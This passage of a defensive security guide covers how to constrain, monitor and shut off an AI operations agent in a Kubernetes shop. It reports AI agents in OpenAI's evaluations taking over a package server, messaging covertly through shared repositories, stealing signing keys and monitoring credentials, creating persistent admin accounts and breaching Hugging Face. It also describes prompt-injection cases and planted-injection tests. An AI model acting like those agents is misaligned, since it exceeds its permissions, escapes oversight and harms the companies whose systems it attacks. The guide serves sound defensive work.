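In an example from Podala Narasimha, an alert prompts an agent to investigate under a service identity. The agent can read data immediately but must wait for an engineer to approve a restart. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a click in the agent's own interface isn't authorisation, so the authorisation server has to issue a grant tied to the approval, perhaps after sending a notification to the engineer's phone. They note that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to agents that need confirmation partway through a task.

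### Where the standards stand

NIST hasn't yet produced a reference design for agent identity. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for advice on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. In November, its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to follow.

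Work at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, is also at an early stage. Its working group on identities for programs adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a new working-group draft in September 2026. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that it has approved it. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments* shows that the group's documents on architecture, identifiers and credentials were still drafts in mid-2026.

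Individual proposals have less standing. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for agents to act on behalf of users, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) covers delegation through a chain of several agents. Podala Narasimha also says there is no standard for this kind of delegation.

The shop doesn't have to wait for these drafts, because token exchange has been a published specification since 2020 and SPIFFE is already in wide use. The team should avoid designs that work only if a draft keeps its current form.

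### When short token lifetimes help

Short token lifetimes help most against copies left in places such as old logs, backups or container images. If a program replaces its token only at expiry, a copy stolen at a random moment stays valid for half the token's lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one. The shop's repository token lasts a year, so replacing it with short-lived tokens would make a large difference.

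A short token lifetime gives little protection if the intruder still controls the pod, because each new token is delivered there too. It also doesn't help if the intruder can issue tokens, as happened at Hugging Face through the storage driver's permissions. Some attacks finish before a token with any practical lifetime would expire: the theft that Microsoft reconstructed took 86 seconds, and scaling the checkout to zero takes a single request.

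NIST recommends tokens that work only if the caller proves it holds a private key. A copied token is useless without the key, but an intruder inside the pod may be able to use the key. Very short token lifetimes make the agent depend more on the token issuer, and if the issuer fails during an outage, the agent could stop working. The shop should remove permissions to issue tokens and narrow what each token allows before shortening token lifetimes.

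### What each check examines

Dana and the agent are both allowed to scale the checkout service, so all the identity checks pass. To stop the call, a check has to examine the requested replica count, which is zero. In the table's last column, an intruder has copied the Kubernetes tool server's token and contacts the API server directly.

| Control | Information it uses | Effect on the agent's call | Effect if the token is stolen |
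|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gateway | Agent, user, tool and arguments | Refuses zero copies | None, because the intruder goes around it |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Source and destination of a connection | None, because the tool server must reach the API server | Blocks pods with no route to the API server |
| RBAC | Account, action, kind of object and namespace | Allows it, because scaling is permitted | Still confines the account to the shop's namespace |
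| Admission policy | Account and full content of the change | Refuses zero copies | Still refuses zero copies |
| Isolated code execution | Activity of a script that the agent runs | None, because no script is involved | None, though it makes theft by a script harder |
| Reviewed pull request (a proposed change in the repository) | Old and new configuration | A reviewer can reject it, if the agent has to use this route | None, because the intruder goes around it |

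If the intruder had instead stolen the credential the agent presents to the gateway, the gateway would still refuse the call, so the outcome depends on which connection the stolen credential opens.

The gateway has to check each tool call's arguments because the same tool can make harmless and harmful changes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* gives an example from CaMeL, the design that separates a planner from a reader. A homeowner asked the agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a message. The planner chose the correct steps, but injected text replaced the ID, and the agent gave access to the attacker.

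The three rules in Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy bar agents from changing the namespaces of the control plane or the agents, deleting programs, or scaling programs to zero. If the API server can't evaluate a rule, it rejects the change.

The shop would have to adapt this policy. The sample covers only ServiceAccounts in a namespace for agents, but the shop's tool server has its own account, and impersonated requests arrive under Dana's name. If an approver merges a change that sets the number of copies to zero, the GitOps controller applies it under yet another account. It would be safer to protect the checkout from every account except a named one for emergencies. The sample also accepts any object that doesn't specify a number of copies. Software sometimes omits a field whose value is zero, so the team should test the rule against every way of scaling a program.

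Even a perfect rule against setting the number of copies to zero wouldn't protect the checkout from other changes. A memory limit of one megabyte would stop the program too, with three copies still configured. The policy therefore also needs a minimum memory limit.

Network rules help prevent data leaks. Podala Narasimha lets the agent's pod reach only the gateway, the model and the DNS service. However, the sample policy permits DNS lookups of any name, and lookups can carry small amounts of data out, so the shop should permit only the names its agent needs.

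If a product update lets the agent run scripts, each session should have its own isolated environment without a ServiceAccount token or outside access. Ordinary containers share the node's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a script escape. gVisor puts a separate layer between the script and that kernel, and Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine.

### Coverage, autonomy and cloud providers

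Podala Narasimha sorts the controls into seven technical layers, plus governance, which covers approvals, spending limits and the agent's degree of autonomy. The data layer keeps secrets out of the model's context and tracks where the text in that context came from. The paper rates each layer's role against the ten threat classes.

| Threat class | Primary protection | Supporting protection |
|---|---|---|
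| Goal hijack | RBAC and admission, gateway, data, governance | Identity, network, detection |
| Tool misuse | RBAC and admission, gateway, governance | Detection |
| Confused deputy | Identity, RBAC and admission | Gateway, detection |
| Tool supply chain | Gateway | RBAC and admission, isolation, network, detection, governance |
| Untrusted code execution | Isolation, detection | Identity, network |
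| Theft of data and credentials | Network, data | Identity, gateway, detection |
| Memory poisoning | Data | Identity, isolation, gateway, governance |
| Runaway action | Gateway, detection, governance | RBAC and admission |
| Spoofing between agents | Gateway | Network |
| Untraceable action | Identity, gateway, governance | Detection |

These ratings are the author's judgement, and the paper reports no measurements of successful attacks, delay or cost. The table can still help identify weak points. The gateway contributes to nine of the ten classes and is the only primary protection for two of them, so a company that adopts this design depends heavily on the gateway.

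The paper also varies the agent's autonomy according to the action and the environment.

| Type of action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused by admission policy |

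Automatic reads depend on roles that exclude secrets and customer data. Scaling to zero should be treated like deletion because it affects customers the same way, and the paper's sample policies deny it outright.

The gateway and admission policies can be the same on every cloud, but isolation and network limits differ. Podala Narasimha describes the position in late 2026:

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
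|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated code execution | No managed option, so the company installs and updates gVisor or Kata itself | Managed Kata virtual machines, on Azure Linux nodes only | Managed gVisor environments, with some started in advance to reduce delay |
| Outbound limits by internet name | Not in Amazon's own network software; requires Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on, which may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod | Built in with Google's newer network software, up to 50 addresses per name |

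### Experiments with mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, central rules limit what programs may do, and the programs can't change those rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* tests SEAgent, a version for AI agents. A language model labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are, and people then check the labels. SEAgent records how information flows between tools during a task and checks each new call against its rules. One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read untrusted outside data.

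On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. None succeeded against SEAgent. On an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 7% to 80% of the time, depending on their type, and SEAgent again blocked them all.

The effect on ordinary work was mixed. The first row below compares both agents on tasks that were each rewritten as a single request. The other rows come from the original multi-turn tasks, with SEAgent's memory component switched on.

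| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks, single request | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks, with memory | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Correct tool calls, all tasks, with memory | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| Time for a one-tool task, with memory | 1.83 seconds | 5.79 seconds |

SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on one-tool tasks and on tasks with three or more tools. Most of the added time came from the memory component. In a separate benchmark with several agents, checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds, and the memory component cut token use by 32% to 39%. The researchers didn't enforce the security rules in that benchmark, so it measured only speed and usefulness.

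SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks in which the agent read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would allow the kind of attack that the rule was meant to prevent.

The shop would face the same problem with its logs. If the team labelled the log tool as an untrusted outside source, SEAgent would block nearly every repair, because the agent reads logs before each repair. If the team labelled it as local or trusted, the rule would miss an injection in a logged web address. The 0% results depend on correct labels and attacks that match the rules. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, and its labels don't change while it runs. The shop would probably use the same idea better by putting investigation and repair in separate sessions.

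### What the controls cost

Constrained impersonation adds some delay because it requires two extra authorisation checks per request, although the API server can reuse recent results. gVisor slows down scripts that make frequent system calls. Blocking outside access stops the agent from looking up a vendor's documentation. Every required approval delays a repair and adds to the approvers' workload.

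Upkeep may be the larger burden, because the same limit appears in several places and somebody has to notice when the copies differ and decide which is right. In Podala Narasimha's own examples, the autonomy table allows automatic changes in development, but the sample gateway policy has no rule permitting restarts or scaling there, so the gateway would refuse them.

A gateway also concentrates access. It handles tokens for every user of the agent and can send calls to every tool server, so an intruder who controls it can act for all of them. Hugging Face's shared broker shows how far one such component can reach. Three restrictions would reduce the danger:

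- The tool servers keep their own credentials, so the gateway never holds them.
- The authorisation server issues a token for a user only in exchange for that user's own recent token, and never exceeds a fixed limit for each agent.
- The agent can't propose changes to the gateway's rules or to admission policies, even if they are in the same repository as the rest of the configuration.

If the gateway fails, the agent should stop working and engineers should use their own access. With one agent and two tool servers, the shop can reasonably start with narrow roles and admission policies, which still apply when an intruder bypasses the gateway. A gateway becomes more worthwhile as the shop adds agents and tool servers.

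### The shop's three removals

The team needs to revoke the leftover administrator token first, because an administrator can delete the admission policies that would otherwise limit an intruder. It should then add a policy that rejects any change by the tool server to a program's secrets or ServiceAccount, so that the tool server can no longer reach another credential by editing a program that loads it. A second policy can reject new secret objects that hold permanent ServiceAccount tokens.

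Admission policies can't protect the customer-data bucket, because it is outside the cluster and the danger is that the agent could read the data. The team should give the cloud tool server's role access only to load figures and the few stored files the agent needs. Token exchange could instead let the agent read the bucket only when acting for one of the four engineers allowed to open it, but an injection during one of their sessions could still reach customer data. It is safer for those four to open the bucket without the agent.

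For the repository path, the shop can use the separate folder and the GitOps account limited to its namespace. The policies on secrets, ServiceAccounts, memory and the number of copies must also cover that account. The agent and the script that updates software versions should have separate repository tokens, and the agent's should be short-lived. With these limits, a harmful proposal that an approver merged could still break the shop's own programs, but it couldn't give the agent control of the cluster as long as the team has also blocked pods from reaching the instance metadata service.

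## Monitoring the paths, stopping an agent and testing the defences

The shop's planned changes close the known paths to cluster administration and customer data, but the agent keeps some permissions that an attacker could misuse. An injection could still make it restart healthy programs, and a careless change to a role could later reopen a path. The team needs records that would reveal either problem and a quick way to stop the agent, and it needs to test both the records and the stop procedure.

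### Which record covers which relationship

The API server's audit log records who made each request, where it came from, what it asked for and whether the server allowed it. Cloud audit logs record much the same information for cloud services. A gateway logs each tool call with its arguments and its decision on the call. Kernel-level monitors such as Falco and Tetragon watch what programs do on a node, including which files they open. Network flow records list which machines connected and how much data they sent, but not the content.

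| Trust relationship | Example in the shop | Where misuse may show | What that record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component acts as another | Someone uses the Kubernetes tool server's token | API server's audit log | Whether the tool server or a thief sent the request, if both use the same address |
| A ServiceAccount obtains a cloud role | The cloud tool server exchanges its token | Cloud audit log | The engineer who asked |
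| One component changes what another runs | The tool server edits the checkout program | API server's audit log and the repository's history | What the edited program does afterwards |
| A program can reach a credential | A process in the web pod contacts the instance metadata service | Kernel-level events and network flows | What the process does with the credential elsewhere |
| One component supplies data to another | A visitor's text reaches the agent | The agent program's log of tool results, or the gateway's log | Whether the text changed the model's choice |
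| A person approves a change | An approver merges a proposal | Repository's history | Whether the approver read it |

Some of these records don't exist unless somebody turns on logging. AWS, for example, doesn't log reads of individual stored files by default, so if the shop uses AWS, it might have no record of someone copying the customer-data bucket. Kubernetes lets a company choose how much detail the audit log keeps about each kind of object. The shop needs to log the full content of changes to programs, because otherwise the log won't show what memory limit somebody set. It should leave out the content of secrets, or passwords will end up in the log.

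The API server's audit log doesn't record commands sent directly to a node's kubelet. Flow records can show the connection, and a kernel-level monitor can show the program that the command started.

Intruders may also attack the monitoring system. On 19 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store. According to OpenAI, these included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. The shop should copy log entries to a separate cloud account within seconds, and no credential in the cluster should be able to delete the copies.

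### Tracing a call back to a person

Suppose an investigator sees that the checkout program's memory limit changed at 15:42 and wants to know who asked for it. The records lead backwards:

1. The API server's audit log shows that the GitOps controller's account made the change.
2. The controller's log identifies the version of the configuration that it applied.
3. The repository's history names the approver who merged that version and links to the proposal.
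4. The proposal contains a trace ID, a unique label that the agent's program created at the start of the session.
5. The program's log lists what happened under that ID, including Dana's request, the tool results the model read and the calls it made.
6. The sign-in record confirms that Dana opened the session.

knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, recommends using a shared ID to connect records of model calls, tool calls, processes, network connections and uses of credentials. Without one, an on-call engineer may see a minor oddity in each of four systems and have no reason to connect them. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, defines a trace ID that programs can pass with each call. The post also advises against copying full prompts and secrets into the logs, since hashes and identifiers are enough to match events.

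The agent's program and the tool servers have to write the trace ID. If the model wrote it, an attacker who controlled the model could blame a change on another engineer's session.

A restart doesn't go through the repository, so the investigator needs another way to link it to the agent's trace. The API server gives each request an audit ID and returns it with the response. If the tool server logs that ID next to the trace ID, the investigator can match the audit record to the trace exactly. Matching by time is less reliable, because an agent makes calls in bursts and several sessions may be active in the same second.

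Podala Narasimha proposes a single trace that runs from the first alert to the API server's audit event, but notes that no convention exists yet for tracing an agent's reasoning.

Shared credentials make it harder to trace an action to whoever requested it. The API server records every engineer's restart under the Kubernetes tool server's account, so if the tool server's log is lost, nothing connects a restart with Dana. Constrained impersonation would fix this for Kubernetes calls by adding Dana's name to the audit log. OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. Many of its research workloads used one credential for an internal package server, so the credential alone couldn't show which workload had acted.

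A complete trace also lets the team use gaps to detect possible token misuse. If a request appears in the audit log under the tool server's account but the tool server has no record of sending it, somebody else may be using the token. The team would first have to rule out automatic retries and lost log entries.

Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 actions only because it had unusually good evidence. Schneier quotes the company as saying that its responders recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over, then matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. Few companies will obtain an intruder's logs, so their own records have to be enough to reconstruct an attack.

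### Signals worth an alert

Elastic, which sells detection software, matched its existing rules to the public account of the Hugging Face intrusion. The security company Anzenna drew up a shorter list of signals from the same account. The table combines signals from both with the unmatched-request check and the baselines that Podala Narasimha proposes.

| Signal | Record | Harmless cause to rule out |
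|---|---|---|
| A credential works from a new place, such as a node's cloud role used outside the cloud | Cloud audit log | The company changed its network |
| An account uses a verb or namespace for the first time | API server's audit log | An engineer added a tool |
| An account requests a token for another identity | API server's audit log | Nodes do this routinely for their own pods |
| One account receives a burst of denials | API server's audit log or gateway log | Somebody removed a permission that a program still needs |
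| An account reads many secrets within a few minutes | API server's audit log | A backup job is running |
| Someone creates a privileged pod | API server's audit log | An administrator is installing a monitoring add-on |
| Many devices join the private network with one key | Network provider's log | The company is adding build machines |
| A request has no matching tool call | API server's audit log and tool server's log | Log entries are missing |

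A verb used for the first time is a better signal for tool servers than for the agent. The agent may combine its tools in a new way every day, but each tool server should only make the kinds of request its tools need. A Kubernetes tool server with no tool for role bindings should not need to read them, whatever the engineer asked.

Podala Narasimha considers a burst of denials a strong sign that an injection is in progress. An attacker who has taken over an agent often doesn't know what the agent is allowed to do and has to find out by trying. The shop has no gateway yet, so its team should watch for denials at the API server and in the cloud.

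Searching outgoing network data for recognisable passwords is less dependable. Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's first automated scan of the captured data found very few secrets because the agents had encoded them. Once responders could decode the data, they found about four times as many. The credential's use from a new address would have stood out even if nobody could read the data.

Elastic also describes habits that distinguish an automated intruder from a person, such as repeating an action that has already worked or following a skilled step with a malformed command. The shop's own agent may well have the same habits, so they can't distinguish it from an intruder. Elastic recommends them only as supporting evidence, and doesn't claim that its rules would catch every variation the intruders tried.

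The signals in the table don't detect harm that looks like ordinary work. For example, if injected text leads the agent to write a misleading incident summary, the agent still uses its usual verbs, namespace and address.

### Why a good rule can produce useless alerts

Suppose the shop monitors 20,000 calls a day, counting requests from the tool servers and the programs around them. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls sounds accurate, but over 30 days it produces

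20,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 600 false alarms.

If the rule also raises one true alert in that time, one alert in 601 is real, or about 0.17%. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take 100 hours to check. An engineer who has dismissed 300 false alarms will probably dismiss the real alert too.

The team could lower the false-alarm rate, but even at 0.001%, the rule would produce six false alarms for each real alert.

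Grouping alerts can help more. The 600 false alarms come to 20 a day, or about 0.14 in each ten-minute period. If they occurred independently, five or more would fall in the same period only about once in 50 years, whereas an intruder exploring a cluster might set off five in a minute. The shop could therefore send single alerts to a daily list and wake somebody when several arrive together. In practice, false alarms also arrive in bursts, for example when a new release breaks a permission for twenty programs at once, so this would happen far more often than once in 50 years. Grouping alerts by account and cause would remove some of these bursts.

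A rule that triggers only after five alerts also misses an attack made in a single request, which may be enough to create a privileged pod or read a decoy's surroundings. Rare and serious events therefore need their own alerts.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential has better odds because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Suppose the shop puts a fake cloud key in a secret object, and a curious engineer or a credential scanner tries it once every three months. That is a third of a false alarm per 30 days. If an intruder also tries the key once in that period, the chance that a given alert is real is

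1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 75%,

compared with 0.17% for the rule that flags unusual calls.

The alert for a decoy key should fire when somebody tries to use the key, because backup jobs and controllers may read every secret in a namespace but have no reason to sign in with what they find. The key should have no permissions, and the cloud must log attempts to use it even though they fail.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face tested several kinds of stolen credential. A decoy among the 136 keys in one secret object might therefore have exposed the intrusion, though the agents went on to use only some of those keys. OpenAI has since begun adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

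Decoys also have serious limits. By the time an intruder tries the fake key, they may have copied the real ones stored beside it. A cautious intruder may avoid keys that look too convenient. A decoy can't detect an injection that misuses the agent's own permissions, because the attacker never needs another credential. The shop's agent might also find the decoy and try it with no attacker involved, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it came across. The team would want to know about that too, but would respond differently.

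### What happened to the alerts in July 2026

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on three occasions around the Hugging Face intrusion, and the first two came before it.

| Date | What responders learned | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A program was probing many network ports. They traced this to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary |
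| 5 July | After an outage late the previous evening, they found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server | They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual use of identities linked to the package server | They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 and had blocked new runs by the next day |

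The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI writes that early signals could have led to an earlier response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the response as central to the incident. The 27 June decision is easier to defend than the resumption ten days later. Port probing is normal in a test of hacking skills, but by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken over a shared server and created an account that would outlast the test.

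Important facts also didn't reach the people who could act on them. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access around 26 May, and responders saw the messages again on 27 June. But OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the messages or their significance.

Even after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI didn't connect it with its own tests. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

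Hugging Face's AI-based detection system combined weak signals from several sources into what the company called "a coherent attack signal", but it didn't raise the alert's severity, so nobody on call received a page. The main intrusion fell on a weekend, when fewer people are likely to be watching a dashboard. Anzenna points out that Hugging Face hasn't published the time of the alert, so outsiders can't calculate how long the missing page delayed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

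OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive a page and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the June decision, when the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The rule also depends on keeping false alarms rare. If the shop paused its agent for 30 minutes to check each of the 20 daily false alarms from the earlier alert rule, the agent would be idle for ten hours a day.

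OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a company shouldn't rely on reading an agent's reasoning as its main alarm.

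### How to stop an agent

The fastest reliable way to stop an agent is to remove its permissions. The API server checks permissions on every request, so once an administrator deletes the agent's role binding, a stolen token is no longer useful, even if it hasn't expired. Deleting the agent's pod instead may leave an intruder free to use credentials copied elsewhere.

Podala Narasimha's shut-off combines several steps that a team should rehearse as a single action: revoke the agent's identity and cloud links, end its sessions at the gateway, block its network traffic and scale it to zero. The paper argues that revoking the identity and the gateway sessions is enough, because the agent has no other route to act. In the shop, the tool servers hold the powerful credentials, so the shut-off has to cover their accounts as well. This order suits the shop:

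1. **Pause the GitOps controller for the agent's configuration.** Otherwise it may restore the role bindings and pods that responders delete.
2. **Remove permissions.** Delete the tool servers' role bindings, deny all actions to their cloud roles and revoke the repository token.
3. **Stop new credentials.** Remove the link between the ServiceAccounts and cloud roles, end the agent's sign-in sessions and block new pods under those accounts.
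4. **Isolate the pods.** Cut their network access, save the evidence and then delete them.
5. **Replace exposed credentials.** Start with any key that can sign tokens, followed by other secrets the agent could read.
6. **Look for what remains.** Check for new accounts, role bindings, pods, scheduled jobs, open configuration proposals and saved memories.

If responders suspect that somebody has stolen a signing key, they should replace it first. In OpenAI's incident, agents stole the key that signed administrator tokens for the package server. Six days later, on 19 July, agents from a different model found key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator token. They didn't need any of the earlier agents' accounts or tokens, so revoking those would not have kept them out.

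During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also had to clean up after the agents, deleting six pods and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 repositories they had used for messages. To stop an agent completely, a company has to know how many copies exist. OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the affected model family by 23 July, but found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

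#### Why a token can outlive its revocation

Services that don't check with a token's issuer keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the issuer has revoked it. Token exchange can extend this period. Suppose an intruder copies a pod's one-hour ServiceAccount token at 14:00, just after Kubernetes issues it, and responders delete the pod at 14:01. The API server now rejects the token, but if the cloud doesn't check with the API server, the intruder can still exchange it at 14:59 for one-hour cloud credentials and keep access until 15:59, almost two hours after responders deleted the pod. Removing the ServiceAccount's link to the cloud role at 14:01 would prevent the exchange. If the intruder had already exchanged the token, responders would also have to deny the cloud role's permissions.

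Cloud permission changes can take minutes to reach every service, and a gateway may briefly cache an earlier decision, so the team should keep testing the revoked credentials until every attempt fails. The team can't always wait for credentials to expire. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's package server issued tokens that were valid for a year.

#### Who decides, and when the agent may return

Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the shop's agent without approval. If the stop was a mistake, engineers handle faults themselves for a while, as they did before the shop had an agent. Restarting it should require two people to agree on the cause and on which tests must pass first. OpenAI blocked the known flaws and resumed its evaluations two days after the 5 July alert, but it had not addressed the agents' habit of communicating through shared systems.

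An agent that makes a fault worse by accident also needs an automatic stop. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs or denials, or after a change that doesn't improve the original problem. For example, if the checkout still fails after one restart, the agent could lose permission to restart that program until an engineer has looked at it.

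Responders may also want to use AI to read thousands of log entries. Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. A team that plans to analyse logs this way should choose and test a model before it needs one.

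### Testing the defences

tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes an approach that treats a failed control as seriously as a breach, because a broken control looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it. Its proponents inject artificial events to find controls that have failed silently. The same idea works for the shop's permissions, its agent and its on-call team.

#### Forbidden paths

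The team can use its attack graph to list paths that must never exist. For each proposed configuration change, an automated check rebuilds the graph and blocks the merge if one of those paths appears. A live test then checks whether the running system matches the graph.

| Forbidden path | What the automated check looks for | Harmless live test |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pod to the node's cloud credentials | A network rule that blocks every pod in the namespace | A test pod tries to contact the metadata service |
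| Kubernetes tool server to any secret | A role without access to secrets, and an admission policy that protects them | The tool server's account tries to add a fake secret to a dummy program |
| Cloud tool server to customer data | A cloud role that excludes the bucket | The role tries to read an empty marker file there |
| Agent's folder in the repository to other namespaces | A GitOps account limited to the shop's namespace | A test proposal tries to change a dummy program elsewhere |

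All four live tests should fail, and each failure should appear in the right log within a set time. If a test succeeds, somebody has reopened a path. If it fails without leaving a record, the control works but the monitoring doesn't. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this kind and recommends having AI agents regularly try to break important security rules.

The tests should run on a schedule as well as at each change, because administrators and cloud providers can change permissions without touching the repository. Overlapping controls need separate tests. Podala Narasimha suggests disabling the controls above each enforcement point and checking whether that point still prevents the harm. In a test cluster, for example, the shop could switch off its tool server's own limits and check whether the admission policy still blocks a request to scale the checkout to zero.

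#### Planted injections

The team can test the agent by planting harmless instructions in log lines, tickets and annotations. A planted line might give a false but plausible cause for a fault and recommend restarting a dummy program. Stock injection phrases make the test too easy. The team should also confirm that the planted text reached the model.

Even if the agent ignores all 100 planted injections, the true success rate of injections could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass such a test nearly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 injections without a single success. Both figures assume that the injections are independent and resemble what an attacker would write. The results are therefore most useful for comparing models or prompts, and the team should repeat the tests whenever either changes.

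#### Replayed incidents

Replaying the records of an old incident tests whether detection rules work together. Elastic built mock data from the public reports on Hugging Face and ran it through its own product, which grouped the alerts into a single chain. The product can therefore organise a known case, but a vendor's test on its own mock data doesn't show how well it would handle a new one.

The shop should mix the replayed records with an ordinary week of its own logs, so that the test also counts false alarms. The test should run until somebody's phone rings, because Hugging Face would have passed a test that ended when the software connected the signals.

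#### Timed shut-off drills

A shut-off drill starts with a test alert and ends when every credential the agent could use has stopped working. The team should record three intervals: from the alert to the page, from the page to the decision, and from the decision to the last successful test call. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to start the shutdown after the alert. It then took more than seven hours to delete one administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon.

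The shop might aim for 15 minutes in total. The agents in the Hugging Face case averaged about 163 recorded actions an hour over their whole campaign, so a similar intruder would take about 40 actions in that time, and more during a burst. The shut-off would come too late to prevent a theft as fast as the 86-second one that Microsoft reconstructed, but it could limit what the intruder does with the credentials afterwards.

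Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, and the engineer on call shouldn't know the date in advance. The team should also check what else stops working when they shut the agent off. If the shut-off breaks an online shop's checkout, for example, people will hesitate to use it in a real incident.

### When the threat model is complete enough

No team can list every possible attack, and no program can decide in general whether a principal will ever gain a permission. The shop can still set a standard for its current configuration. It could call the threat model complete when it can produce evidence for each of these statements:

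- Every credential in the inventory has a named owner, a known lifetime and a revocation method that the team has tested. No row has "unknown" under its other users.
- Every arrow in the attack graph has a record that could reveal its misuse, or a note explaining why the team accepts the gap.
- The graph contains none of the forbidden paths, and the latest live tests agree with it.
- For 20 changes chosen at random from the audit log, somebody outside the team can find the requester, the session and the approval, or the rule that made approval unnecessary.
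- Each alert that can wake somebody has a measured number of false alarms per month, and a test alert has reached the on-call engineer in the past month.
- The last unannounced drill met its time limit, and every revoked credential failed when the team tried it.
- A named person has accepted each remaining risk, such as a misleading summary or a harmful change that an approver merges, and has set a date to reconsider it.
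- The team has agreed which events reopen the model. These should include a new tool, a new model, an added permission, a cluster add-on and any incident in which the agent did something that the graph said it couldn't do.
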